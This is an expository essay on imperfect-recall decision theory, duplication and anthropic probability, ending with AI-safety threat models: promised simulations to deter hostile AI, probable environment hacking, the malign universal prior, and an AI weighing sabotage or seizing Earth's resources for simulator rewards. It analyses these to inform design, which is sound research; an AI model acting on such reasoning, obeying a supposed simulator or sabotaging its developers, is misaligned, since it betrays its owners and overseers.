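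### Pairing beliefs with decisions

The driver needs a rule for forming beliefs and a rule for making decisions, and he keeps to the best plan only if the two rules are compatible.

The driver can form beliefs by counting exits, as above, which makes an exit more probable the more often drivers reach it. Or he can split journeys, giving each complete journey the probability it had in the plan and dividing that probability equally among the exits on it. Under the best plan, a third of journeys end at the first exit and two thirds include both exits. Splitting journeys therefore gives the first exit the whole of the one third and half of the two thirds, for a probability of 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3.

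The driver can use causal decision theory, in which he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and considers only what his present action will cause. In evidential decision theory, he treats his choice as evidence of what he does in the same situation elsewhere, so he assumes he follows the same rule at both exits.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox, because the driver at one exit can't control what he does at the other. Suppose he counts exits, which gives a probability of 0.6 that he is at the first and 0.4 that he is at the second, and assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. Leaving now is worth $0.4\times4=1.6$. Continuing is worth 2 on average at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is also $0.6\times2+0.4\times1=1.6$. He therefore has no reason to depart from his plan. In *The Forgetful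 Passenger*, they repeat that the best decision at the planning stage is also best at the exit.

Splitting journeys works with evidential decision theory. The driver recalculates his beliefs for each rule he considers, and each journey keeps its planned probability. The value of a rule at the exit is then $4p-3p^2$, the same as before he set out, so he again picks 2/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats these two pairings as the natural ones and calls the belief rules "generalized thirding" and "generalized double halving".

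If the driver swaps the partners, he loses a little in each case.

| Beliefs | Behaviour at the other exit | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count exits | Fixed | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Split journeys | Same as here | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Count exits | Same as here | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Split journeys | Fixed | 0.74 | 1.32 |

Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a bet that seems to count against splitting journeys. A fair coin decides whether someone faces one decision or two. If there are two, they forget the first before making the second. (The Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, has the same structure.) At each decision, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one decision and loses $1 if there are two. Someone who splits journeys thinks the two cases equally likely and expects to gain 5 cents. But if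 they always accept, they lose $2 half the time, so they lose 45 cents on average.

The bet works only on someone who treats their other decision as fixed. If they realise that they will accept both times or neither, they can calculate the loss of 45 cents and refuse, without changing their belief about the coin. Someone who counts decisions also refuses, because they give the two-decision case a probability of 2/3. Whether someone accepts the bet therefore depends on both their beliefs and their decision rule. This makes it difficult to settle the Sleeping Beauty dispute by asking which beliefs lead to sensible actions. Conitzer examines that approach in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*

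Grove and Halpern pointed out that counting exits has its own odd consequence. Before setting out, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up his journey. At the first exit he comes to, he values the journey at 1.6 and would refuse that price, although he always knew that he would reach an exit. His valuation rises because the count includes the long journeys, which pay better, twice. Splitting journeys avoids this.

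Treating the other decision as fixed can also leave an agent with a bad plan. Suppose a forgetful robot has to choose twice between a left and a right button. It earns 1 point for pressing left both times, 2 for pressing right both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assumes that its other press is "left", pressing right would earn nothing, so it keeps pressing left. However, Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an agent that reasons this way never has a reason to abandon the best plan if it is already following it.

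They were not convinced that the driver must treat his other decision as fixed. If he changes his mind now, they asked, why shouldn't he take that as evidence of what he will do when the same circumstances arise again? At the end of their reply to critics, they were still unsure how to resolve the paradox, but they had no doubt that a driver who can commit himself in advance should commit to the best plan. A robot's designer can make that kind of commitment, because the robot will run the same program at both exits.

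The problem also arises without forgetfulness. Isbell interpreted such an agent as an organisation whose members share its interests but cannot communicate, and *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, also includes team games. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach of treating the other decision as fixed, applying it to games with several players, and shows that such games always have at least one equilibrium of this kind.

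### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is on a moon base and about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate is reading the same message and having the same experiences. If the duplicate does not surrender, the Force will torture him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is as likely as not to be the duplicate, and so should surrender.

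Elga bases this on the indifference principle that similar centred worlds deserve equal probability. Two centred worlds are similar if they share a possible world and the individuals at their centres can't tell their situations apart. Because of the first condition, the principle does not require people to think they are as likely as not to be brains in vats. A world in which a brain in a vat has their experiences would usually be a different world from the one they believe they live in.

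To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, but they make the duplicate whatever the result. Al and the duplicate then wake in the same state of mind, so Al can't tell whether the coin landed heads or tails, or whether he is Al or the duplicate. He could therefore be in any of four situations.

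1. Al's probability of heads should be 10 per cent, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he found out that he was Al, it should still be 10 per cent, because the coin has no effect on the duplication.
3. If he found out that either he was Al and the coin landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it landed tails, it should again be 10 per cent.

Write $HA$ for heads and being Al, $TD$ for tails and being the duplicate, and so on. The second and third premises give

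$$\frac{P(HA)}{P(HA)+P(TA)}=\frac{P(HA)}{P(HA)+P(TD)}=0.1$$

so $P(TA)$ and $P(TD)$ must be equal. Tails has a total probability of 90 per cent, which makes each of them 45 per cent. The second premise then makes $P(HA)$ 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for $P(HD)$. Al's probability of being Al is therefore 45 + 5, or 50 per cent.

Elga supports the third premise, the controversial one, with a version of the case in which only one person wakes. The researchers put the duplicate into a coma if the coin lands heads, and Al if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows what the third premise describes, that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that this person has no new evidence about the coin, since somebody was going to wake in that state of mind either way.

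### Objections to indifference

Elga rejects the objection that Al should trust his memory of being Al. He agrees that people should normally trust their memories, but thinks Al's knowledge of the experiment defeats that trust. If Al trusted his memory on waking in the coma version, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads and that he had escaped the coma. But the duplicate would reach the same conclusion, and the researchers wake the duplicate nine times out of ten. Elga also rejects a compromise in which the memories still count a little and raise the probability of heads slightly above 10 per cent.

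One could also object, as Schwarz's reply to the Shangri-La story suggests, that the original was certain who he was before the duplication and has had no evidence against it since. But as with the traveller, no designer can build this certainty into the original alone.

Other critics think the argument for the third premise is circular. Suppose Al would give a probability $x$ to being Al before taking into account which of them is awake. By Bayes' rule, waking in the coma version makes his probability of heads

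$$\frac{0.1x}{0.1x+0.9(1-x)}$$

This is 10 per cent only if $x$ is one half, which is what Elga set out to prove. If $x$ were 0.9, the result would be 50 per cent. Elga could answer that Al has no such $x$ to start from, since he went to sleep certain that he was Al, and that the premise is based on the coin's known 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The dispute is then about whether Al learns anything about the coin by waking, which the calculation can't settle.

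Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that indifference principles confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone about to toss a fair coin faces a risk with known odds. Dr. Evil has no known odds of being the duplicate, so it may be a mistake for him to assign that a probability as exact as 50 per cent. Weatherson adds that such principles tend to produce incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases. If there were infinitely many duplicates, for example, no equal probabilities could add up to one. He also questions Elga's notion of evidence. If evidence can include facts that a person knows, as in Weatherson's view of Sati and Joe, two people in the same state of mind may have different evidence.

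These objections carry less weight for a designer than for Dr. Evil. The designer has to give the original and the duplicate the same response to the same input, and can ask how good each response would be overall. To answer that, the designer must decide how much the original and the duplicate each count.

Elga draws a further conclusion about scepticism. People can reasonably give little probability to the hypothesis that nothing exists except one deluded brain, even if their evidence does not rule it out. They have no such excuse once they are confident that someone else is in the same state of mind. He illustrates this with Hartry Field's story of a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and notices that the program feeding them is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". (Elga is uneasy that people could exploit his principle by making duplicates to influence someone.)

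### Nine possible copies

Elga's principle is a rule for dividing probability among the situations within one world. It does not determine whether a world should become more probable because it contains more copies of the agent.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that nine copies of an agent exist alongside the original, all with the same memory. The agent can take an action that gains 1 point for the original and loses 2 points for each copy that takes it. The original and the copies run the same program, so either all of them take the action or none do.

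One agent leaves the probability of the copies' world at 10 per cent and divides it equally among the ten individuals there. Its probability of being a copy is 9 per cent, and it expects to gain $0.91\times1-0.09\times2=0.73$ points by acting. Another agent also weights each world by how many individuals in it share its memory. The two worlds then have weights of $0.1\times10=1$ and $0.9\times1=0.9$. Nine tenths of the larger weight belongs to copies, so the agent's probability of being one is $0.9/1.9$, or 47 per cent. (Orseau and Ring's formula for the probability of a memory also counts occurrences, with discounts for later steps.)

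An updateless agent doesn't need either figure, because it uses its prior probabilities to pick the best rule before it has any input. If it counts every individual's points, acting is worth 1 point in the world without copies and $1-18=-17$ in the world with them, which averages −0.8 when weighted by its prior probabilities. If it counts only the original's points, acting is worth 1 point in both worlds.

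| Agent | Probability of being a copy | Value of acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the world's probability at 10% | 9% | +0.73 | Act |
| Weights worlds by number of individuals | 47% | −0.42 | Refrain |
| Updateless, counts everyone's points | Not needed | −0.8 | Refrain |
| Updateless, counts only the original's points | Not needed | +1 | Act |

The −0.42 is the −0.8 divided by 1.9, the average number of individuals. An agent that weights worlds by the number of individuals in them and cares only about its own points therefore makes the same choice here as an updateless agent that adds up everyone's points. The +0.73 also corresponds to an updateless agent, one that averages the points within each world instead of adding them. An observer who saw only the decisions could not tell whether two agents disagreed about probabilities or about whose points matter.

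An agent that leaves the probability at 10 per cent will not necessarily act, either. If it cared about all the copies and assumed that they would choose as it does, it would calculate −0.8 and refrain.

The agent that weights worlds by number refrains from acting whenever there might be more than five copies. The agent that leaves the world's probability alone would act however many there were, because its chance of being a copy can never exceed 10 per cent. Weighting by number can also lead to extreme beliefs. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a billion copies exist, the agent that does so becomes 99.9 per cent sure that it is one of them.

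### Choosing a rule before any input arrives

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions are correlated simply because his memory is imperfect. An updateless agent accounts for such correlations by evaluating the whole rule. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass use a related interpretation of games, in which players commit to their strategies before the game.

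An updateless agent deals with false memory differently. The agents in earlier sections needed a hypothesis about how a record might be wrong, and then had to work out how far to believe the record. An updateless agent uses the record only to select which branch of the rule to follow, so it does not need to decide whether the record is true.

Suppose that in 100 mornings, the cleaning robot's room is clean 80 times and its log correctly says so. On 5 of the 20 dirty mornings, an intruder changes the log to say "clean". The robot loses 20 points if it leaves the room dirty and 1 point if it checks, and any other losses are the same whatever it does. Whenever the log says "clean", the robot can either stop or check. Always stopping loses 100 points in total and always checking loses 85, so checking is the better rule.

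An agent that updates would get the same answer here, provided it treats the log as a reading that could be false. It would put the chance of a dirty room at 5 in 85 and expect to lose 1.18 points by stopping. The updateless agent's prior includes the false-memory hypothesis. If that prior left out the intruder, the agent would be as easy to fool as any other.

The two approaches lead to different actions if the intruder can read the robot's program and changes the log only when the robot would be fooled. Stopping still loses 100 points, but checking now loses only 80, because the intruder no longer changes the log of a robot that checks. Suppose an updating robot knows that its program checks. When it sees "clean", it can infer that nobody has changed the log, so checking seems to waste a point and it stops. But a robot that reasons this way has a program that stops, so the intruder changes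 the log after all. The updateless robot checks every time, even though it can work out that the room is clean.

### What updateless choice costs

That robot loses points on 80 checks that never find anything. It checks only because an intruder might come if it stopped, and experience may never show whether that intruder exists. As long as the robot keeps checking, its log will look the same whether it is deterring an intruder or there is none. If $q$ is the prior probability that the intruder exists, the robot loses $100q$ points on average by stopping and 80 by checking, so it checks whenever $q$ is above 0.8. If the designers set $q$ to 0.9 and were wrong, the robot could go on wasting points for years.

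An updateless agent can still learn in the ordinary sense, because its rule can prescribe different actions after different evidence. But it still weights every branch by its prior probability, including branches that the evidence has ruled out. It may accept a loss in its actual situation for the sake of one that never happened, and a mistake in the prior can therefore do harm long after it would have stopped affecting an updating agent.

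Designers also have to decide whose outcomes count, and in the nine-copies example this choice alone reverses the decision. If only the original's points count, each copy accepts a loss of 2 points to benefit an individual it may never meet. Designers cannot determine whether that is right from evidence about how many copies exist.

Finding the best rule can be far harder than finding the best act, because a rule picks an action for every possible log. There are about a million possible logs with 20 yes-or-no entries. If the agent has two possible actions for each log, the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. In many problems the agent can choose the best action for each log separately, but this doesn't always work when its response to one log affects which logs it will receive.

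Updateless choice also leaves open what the agent should believe. Suppose someone asks the agent in the nine-copies example how likely it is to be a copy, and penalises it by the squared error of its answer. Its best answer is 47 per cent if the penalties are summed over all individuals, but 9 per cent if they are averaged within each world.

### Agents that may be copied or teleported

Computer programs are easy to copy, so an artificial agent could actually face such choices. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau asked how anyone could identify an agent as a single entity if it can duplicate itself and split across many machines.

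He built a formal setting for the problem in *The Multi-Slot Framework*, a paper in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), which Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider edited. Each agent occupies a numbered slot, such as a computer. At every step, the environment can copy an agent into other slots or delete it. To keep the mathematics manageable, Orseau assumes that the agents don't interact. They do not see their slot numbers, so an agent with history $h$ has to estimate which slot it is in:

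$$P(i\mid h)=\frac{\nu(h^i=h)}{\sum_j\nu(h^j=h)}$$

Here $\nu$ is the environment, and $\nu(h^i=h)$ is the probability that the agent in slot $i$ has history $h$. In the nine-copies example, the original's slot contributes 1 to the denominator and each of the other nine contributes 0.1. The agent's probability of being a copy is again $0.9/1.9$, so this estimate matches the result of the rule that weights worlds by number.

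The agent also needs to know whose future rewards to plan for. Orseau found no single obvious way to extend AIXI to this case and defined several agents. A copy-centred agent divides its concern equally among all its copies at each step. It can't give every copy full weight, because the number of copies might grow faster than discounting shrinks future rewards, which would make the total infinite. A slot-centred agent cares only about what happens in a particular slot, much as someone might care about the balance of one bank account.

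Orseau (2014), in *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, gave these agents two forms of teleportation. In the simpler form, the agent receives reward $R'$ if it stays where it is and $R$ if it moves to another slot. The copy-centred agent moves whenever $R$ is larger than $R'$. The slot-centred agent stays whenever $R'$ is positive, because it places no value on a reward in another slot.

In the other form, the environment first makes a copy, which earns $R$. The original stays behind for one step, earns nothing, and is then deleted. The outcome is almost the same, with one agent in a new slot, but the copy-centred agent now gives half its concern to the doomed original. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, always staying is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$ and always copying is worth $R/(2-\gamma)$, so it agrees to copying only if

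$$R>R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward for copying must be more than 11 times the reward for staying, and if $\gamma$ is 0.99, more than 101 times. So with one step of overlap, an agent that would otherwise teleport for any small gain nearly always refuses. The threshold depends on Orseau's choice to weight the copies equally, which he calls arbitrary.

Ordinary AIXI has no concept of copies. After suitable experience, it picks whichever action has given more reward, in both forms of teleportation. Orseau attributes this to an "anthropic effect". Any agent still there to choose has survived all its past copyings and remembers the rewards, so it never expects to be the one that the environment deletes. Its record is accurate but contains only the survivors' experience.

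A slot-centred agent that has to learn how copying works can acquire its sense of identity by habit. Orseau considered one that cares about slot 1 and gets the same reward for copying as for staying. If its designers force it to follow a fixed policy for long enough, it will keep following that policy afterwards. The agent considers only hypotheses in which it has always been in slot 1. If it has always copied itself, the remaining hypotheses are those in which copying has kept it in slot 1, and in some of them changing its habit would take it elsewhere. In the same way, an agent that has never copied itself becomes attached to staying.

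Orseau also describes an environment that copies every agent at every step, then shows 0 to one of the resulting pair and 1 to the other. After 20 steps there are about a million agents, one for each possible sequence of 20 observations. Whatever a robot with two possible observations has seen, some agent in this environment has seen it too, so the robot's history can never be evidence against the copying environment. An environment that chose the observations by tossing a coin, by contrast, would have produced the robot's particular sequence of 20 only about one time in a million. But the copying environment shows both possible observations next, whatever the robot does, so the hypothesis that the robot is in it gives the robot no reason to prefer one action to another.

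## When the inputs might come from a simulation

Under a simulation hypothesis, someone's computer produces all of the agent's inputs, and the room, the camera and the log exist only as parts of that computation. Like Orseau's copying environment, the simulator could fit every possible history, but it might also respond to what the agent does.

This is different from a sensor fault, which leaves the rest of the world in place. A robot that suspects its camera can consult a second one, but a simulator supplies the pictures from both. Bayes' rule shows the difficulty. If $h$ is the agent's history, then

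$$\frac{P(\text{simulated}\mid h)}{P(\text{real}\mid h)}=\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})}\times\frac{P(h\mid\text{simulated})}{P(h\mid\text{real})}$$

If simulated agents have the same histories as real ones, with the same frequencies, the last factor is 1. The odds then stay at their prior value, however long the agent observes.

A robot might be able to detect a poor simulation by testing for flaws. Suppose the robot starts with a 10 per cent chance of being in a simulation, and half of all simulations would fail a particular test. If the robot sees a pass, the chance falls to 5.3 per cent. But a simulator that can edit the robot's memory could replace the record of every failed test with a pass. The robot would then remember a pass in either case, so remembering a pass would not help it judge whether it was in a simulation.

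Dainton (2002) writes in *Innocence Lost* that it would be a mistake to dismiss the idea that we live in a simulation as one more radical sceptical possibility. He cites Nick Bostrom's argument that if computers kept improving at close to the rate they were then, there would be a strong probability that we live in a simulation. Elga's indifference principle does not usually cover brains in vats, but it could apply to simulated people who share a world with the originals and cannot tell which of the two they are.

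### Acting on a doubt that no reading can settle

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) that the possibility of living in a simulation can matter even when nothing in the world hints at one. He says decisions should depend on a weighted average over the worlds one might live in. If an action has different consequences in a simulation, and the agent cares about them, even a small probability of being in one should have some weight in the decision.

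Suppose the cleaning robot can spend 3 points today on repairing its charger, which will earn it 4 points next week. If $s$ is the chance that it is in a simulation that ends tonight, the repair is worth $4(1-s)-3$ points on average. This is positive only when $s$ is below 25 per cent. A robot that puts $s$ at 30 per cent does not repair the charger, even though it accepts every reading that shows the charger is broken.

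Hanson imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run so that one person from the future can attend. It covers one night, the people in the building and perhaps a few others visible from it. If the guest leaves for the city, the simulator may erase the party and fill the streets with new people. A simulated partygoer who wants to live would try to keep everyone entertained and discourage them from leaving. They would have less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would end before they retired and would not include Ethiopia.

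Nobody knows which kind of simulation they might be in, so Hanson looks for advice that holds across many kinds. He expects most simulations to be made for entertainment, as most are today, and few to run through all of human history. He therefore suggests living more for today, caring less about strangers, being entertaining, and keeping famous people happy in case one of them is a visitor from outside the simulation.

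Hal Finney, in a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, counted 21 "if"s in the essay and objected that such reasoning depends heavily on what the simulators want. Mark Walker added in another message that experimenters might want to study people who don't know they are in a simulation. If the experimenters shut down simulations whose inhabitants catch on, people should act as if they were not in one. Hanson's essay allows for this motive too, but a different assumption about what simulators want can easily reverse the advice. If half the possible simulators would reward an action and the other half would punish it equally, the simulation hypothesis gives no reason to do it or avoid it. Hanson's conclusions hold only if the motives lean one way, and his evidence for that is an analogy with the simulations people make now.

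### Promising to simulate an AI

A simulator could also announce its motives in advance, which Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 as a way to deter a hostile AI. People would announce that if they eventually built an AI they could trust, they would use it to simulate many of the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead. Simulated AIs that spared humanity would get what they wanted, and the simulators would shut down the rest. A real hostile AI could not rule out being one of the simulated ones, so it would have a reason to spare people, much as Dr. Evil has a reason to surrender.

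The threat of being shut down in a simulation works best on an AI with a limited goal. Suppose an AI wants only to finish a long calculation. It will succeed with probability 0.99 if it seizes the Earth's resources and 0.95 if it leaves people alone, but simulators will stop any simulated AI that seizes them. If the AI assigns probability $s$ to being in such a simulation, seizing the Earth gives it a $0.99(1-s)$ chance of success, so sparing people is better once $s$ is above about 4 per cent. But an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible may as well act as though it is outside the simulation, because nothing it does inside makes a real paperclip.

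A later version of the proposal therefore offers a reward outside the simulation. An AI that spares the Earth gives up one planet if it is real and receives ten real planets if it is simulated. If $s$ is the probability that it is simulated, it gains $10s-(1-s)$ planets on average, which is positive when $s$ is above about 9 per cent. Suppose half of all civilisations like ours keep control of their AI, and each of those runs two simulations of a takeover. There would then be two simulated takeovers for every real one, which would put $s$ at two thirds.

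Critics answer that the simulators would not know which AIs to simulate. Suppose an AI of one exact design arises in one real takeover in a thousand, but the simulators have to guess and produce it in only one simulation in a billion. Even with two simulations per takeover, the odds that this AI is in a simulation are 2 in a million. Defenders reply that the AI doesn't know how often its design really arises either. Its maker's name and its planet's gravity are as surprising to it in a real world as in a simulated one, so these details aren't evidence either way and $s$ remains two thirds.

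The disagreement depends on whether the AI can judge what real worlds are like better than the simulators can. A newly built AI probably couldn't, if the simulators had the resources of many star systems. It could later become able to, so under the proposal it would commit itself to sparing people before it gets much smarter. An AI might also take over before it considers any of this, or have been built to assume that its world is real. Other simulators, with other goals, might reward it for destroying humanity. The promise also depends on whether the people who had to keep it would give away planets to help people in a world they had never seen.

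*Message to Any Future AI* suggests using messages to make an AI wonder whether it is in a simulation that tests its benevolence. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes giving AIs a whole worldview based on this possibility, called Simulation Theology. The proposal draws on research on psychopathic populations, in which believing that someone is always watching and that consequences are inevitable reduces antisocial behaviour. Both approaches would give the AI a prior about who its simulators are and what they want, but an AI that can revise its world model might come to doubt that prior too.

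### Hacking the most probable environment

If some people can influence an AI by promising to simulate it, so can others. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem "probable environment hacking". He credits Paul Christiano with recognizing it as a security problem and describes Nelson's proposal as a less general forerunner.

The danger arises when an agent's goal refers to the causes of its inputs. Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, and it identifies its owner as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. Suppose also that a distant superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, runs 99 simulations of the robot, each receiving the same keystrokes as the real one. If the robot gives all 100 cases equal probability, it concludes that the simulator is most likely the cause of the keystrokes, and therefore its owner. If the simulator wants the building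 unlocked, the robot unlocks it, even in the one case where the building is real.

The attack changes the robot's beliefs about what the keystrokes refer to. The robot received those keystrokes and read them correctly, so checking them again would not help.

The superintelligence may not need to run the simulations, because the harm comes from the robot's own model of the superintelligence. It would take fewer resources if the robot merely expected to be simulated. A robot with a good enough model would realize that no simulations were being run. But simulating an early AI takes very few resources compared with the value of controlling that AI's future, so running the simulations could still be worthwhile.

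Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which he expects the attack to work by default. A different design choice would remove each of them.

| Condition | Design that removes it |
|---|---|
| The agent reasons about what causes its inputs, using naturalised induction or something similar | An agent that has no hypotheses about what causes its inputs |
| It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens in its part of the universe, and to use logical decision theories | An agent that does not model distant minds |
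| Beliefs about the environment are enough to redirect its goal | A goal that also requires a direct input, such as a signal from a switch |

(An agent with a logical decision theory chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure outputs everywhere, including in other agents' models of it. A superintelligence of this kind could treat the robot's predictions about it as something it can influence.)

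The first design choice, giving the agent no hypotheses about the causes of its inputs, would prevent the attack, but it would also leave the agent unable to suspect faults such as a frozen camera.

Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, thinks the danger depends on how convinced the AI is that it is in a simulation. In the weak regime, its beliefs about simulations lead to a small number of errors. People can limit the damage by correcting them, provided that a few errors cannot do much harm. This condition is hard to meet because the same error may appear in every prediction system at once and last until somebody intervenes. In the strong regime, the AI is perhaps 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano regards this as a failure of learning, because after being wrong a hundred times the AI should have learned that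 it is not in a simulation.

How quickly an AI can learn that it is not in a simulation depends on what it expects simulators to do. If it starts out 99.999 per cent sure that it is in one, the odds are about 100,000 to 1. If it expects every simulator to toss a fair coin each time it obeys, and to visibly reward it on heads, then after obeying 17 times without a reward it should think it more likely that the world is real. If it expects simulators to reveal themselves only after it has handed over control, it would learn nothing from going unrewarded before then.

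Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the AI's belief that it is in a simulation might be correct. A distant superintelligence could really create a million simulations of the AI, and a process that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one. Christiano answered that giving every observer equal probability is a critical learning failure, and that calling such beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy. AIXI doesn't divide probability equally among observers. Its mixture also includes predictors that contradict the simulation argument, some of them quite simple, which limits how sure it can become that it is in a simulation.

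### Simulators inside the universal prior

Another of Christiano's arguments does not require a simulator near the agent. AIXI weights programs by simplicity, using what is called the universal prior. Christiano thinks some of the programs with the most weight may contain inhabitants who want to mislead whoever uses the prior.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how a short program can describe a whole universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, takes about 4 bytes to specify in a suitable language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life needs another 8, and a rule for reading output from one of the cells needs 2. With some margin, the total is about 16 bytes, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000. The universal prior does not penalise long running times, so the program can run long enough for intelligent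 life to evolve.

Some inhabitants work out that their universe has simple laws, and therefore that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. If they want to influence other universes, they look for places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision. They then work out which parts of their universe are easiest to read as output, and use those parts to broadcast what the decision-maker's camera will show. They predict accurately until the decision arrives, then change the prediction to get the result they want.

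The program has to compete with an honest one that simulates our universe and reads the camera directly. Suppose the honest program needs 300 bits for the laws and starting conditions and 200 more to single out the camera, a total of 500. The inhabitants' program needs 128 bits, or 16 bytes. If they spread their influence evenly over $2^{340}$ possible targets, singling out this camera in effect adds 340 bits, for a total of 468. The 32-bit difference gives their program more than 4 billion times the weight of the honest one, so their prediction would decide what the agent does. (These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.)

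The inhabitants save bits by ignoring targets that don't matter to them. Xu estimates that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring everything else gives each remaining target a billion to a trillion times as much weight, which saves 30 to 40 bits. Without that saving, most or all of the 32-bit lead in the example would disappear, so the argument depends heavily on how well the inhabitants can find their targets.

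Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and later switches to deception needs no extra code for the switch, so the switch is no reason to expect it to be longer than an honest program. The switch follows from the plans of the program's simulated inhabitants, just as a program that simulates a chess player need not list the player's moves.

The inhabitants might also be unable to find the output. In a standard model of computation, the instructions that write output can be independent of those that run the universe, and nothing inside the universe reveals the output instructions. A small machine might have 80 of them with three possibilities each, giving $3^{80}$ combinations. Guessing the right one would add about 127 bits to the inhabitants' total in the example, and the honest program would win easily. Defenders answer that the inhabitants can send the same message in many places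 at once instead of guessing exactly. They only have to reach a larger share of the possible output rules than the tiny share that reads one camera on Earth.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the objection that beings inside a computer program cannot use the universal prior, or simulate anyone who does, because nobody can compute it. A commenter replies that understanding a predictor well enough to influence it may take far less computing power than running it. That is often true of ordinary algorithms, but it is less clearly true of an uncomputable predictor, because the beings would have to predict the result of a calculation that no program can finish.

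Even inhabitants who could do all this might choose not to, because studying other universes would take enormous amounts of computation that they could use for something they value at home. Xu answers that the computation required is roughly fixed while the number of targets is large, and that some universes may have computing power to spare. Inhabitants of different universes might also want opposite things, so that their efforts cancel out. But a universe whose description is 10 bits shorter has about 1,000 times the weight, so the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a decision could outweigh the others.

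Designers could switch to a speed prior, which also penalises running time, typically by one bit for every doubling. If the inhabitants' program runs $2^{100}$ times as long as the honest one, it loses 100 bits and goes from 32 bits ahead to 68 behind. Xu warns that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still come out ahead, and cites Evan Hubinger's argument that even fast programs could be malign. For instance, a fast program might search for another program and then rely on what it finds.

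A designer could also let very precise historical data determine which version of the prior the agent uses. Inhabitants who could not predict the version would lose the advantage they get from targeting universes that favour them, which Xu estimates at 20 to 30 bits. The method fails if the inhabitants can simulate history accurately enough, or if inhabitants of different universes cooperate to cover all the versions.

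In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy says the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simple explanations, is Cartesian, and can work out what kinds of minds simple universes tend to produce. She therefore thinks the universal prior is not really to blame. In her story, wizards summon a being to save their world. The being discovers the laws of that world but can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard or a milkmaid. A simulation would explain this, because simulators would have a reason to focus on the one mind powerful enough to be worth influencing.

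Every hypothesis a Cartesian agent considers needs a bridge rule to pick the agent's inputs out of the universe. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* argues that this rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Simulators can make the agent's inputs easy to pick out, which shortens the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy therefore thinks a robust defence probably requires giving up the Cartesian design.

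A commenter objected that people would not harm their families because of an argument about distant universes, so an AI could also stop and ask whenever a strange argument conflicted with its ordinary motives. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act. An AI that ignored hypotheses below some probability could still accept the simulation hypothesis, because from a Cartesian point of view it might be astronomically more likely than the truth.

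### What the remedies give up

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends that the first advanced AIs not think about aliens. This would also guard against other dangers, such as blackmail by an imagined superintelligence, or a model of a hostile mind detailed enough to take over the AI running it. The AI would have to avoid some ordinary scientific questions, including why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. Its designers would also have to counter its tendency to consider anything that might help it predict the world.

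One critic on Arbital finds the concern unconvincing because an AI with that much computing power would already be reasoning about how to think, so its designers would have to make sure anyway that it could judge which thoughts were safe. The reply is that an AI with deliberately limited goals might hold back most of its abilities, while a hostile mind inside it would not. For AIXI, a rule against thinking about aliens would not help, because the programs that contain them are already in its mixture and affect its predictions whether or not it thinks about them.

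A direct sensory check would require the agent to receive a particular input before doing anything drastic. The robot might unlock the building only after someone pressed a physical button, so no belief about its owner or about simulators would be enough by itself to make it unlock the building. But if the button was broken, the robot couldn't act on a correct belief, and an agent whose goal depended on the signal could have a reason to fake it.

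Defining the whole goal on inputs does not remove the problem either. A reward-seeking AI cares about the reward it receives, not who causes its keystrokes, so nobody can redirect its goal by changing what "owner" refers to. But a simulator controls its reward too. The AI's developers provide the nearest incentives, while distant incentives come from anyone else who might reward it, such as a simulator or a future group that gained control of it. If the developers offer 1 point for honest work and the AI sees a 2 per cent chance that a simulator will give 100 points for sabotage, sabotage is worth 2 points on average. Designers could try to make the AI care only about reward during its present task. It would then ignore offers of later reward, but a simulator could still reward it at any step of the task.

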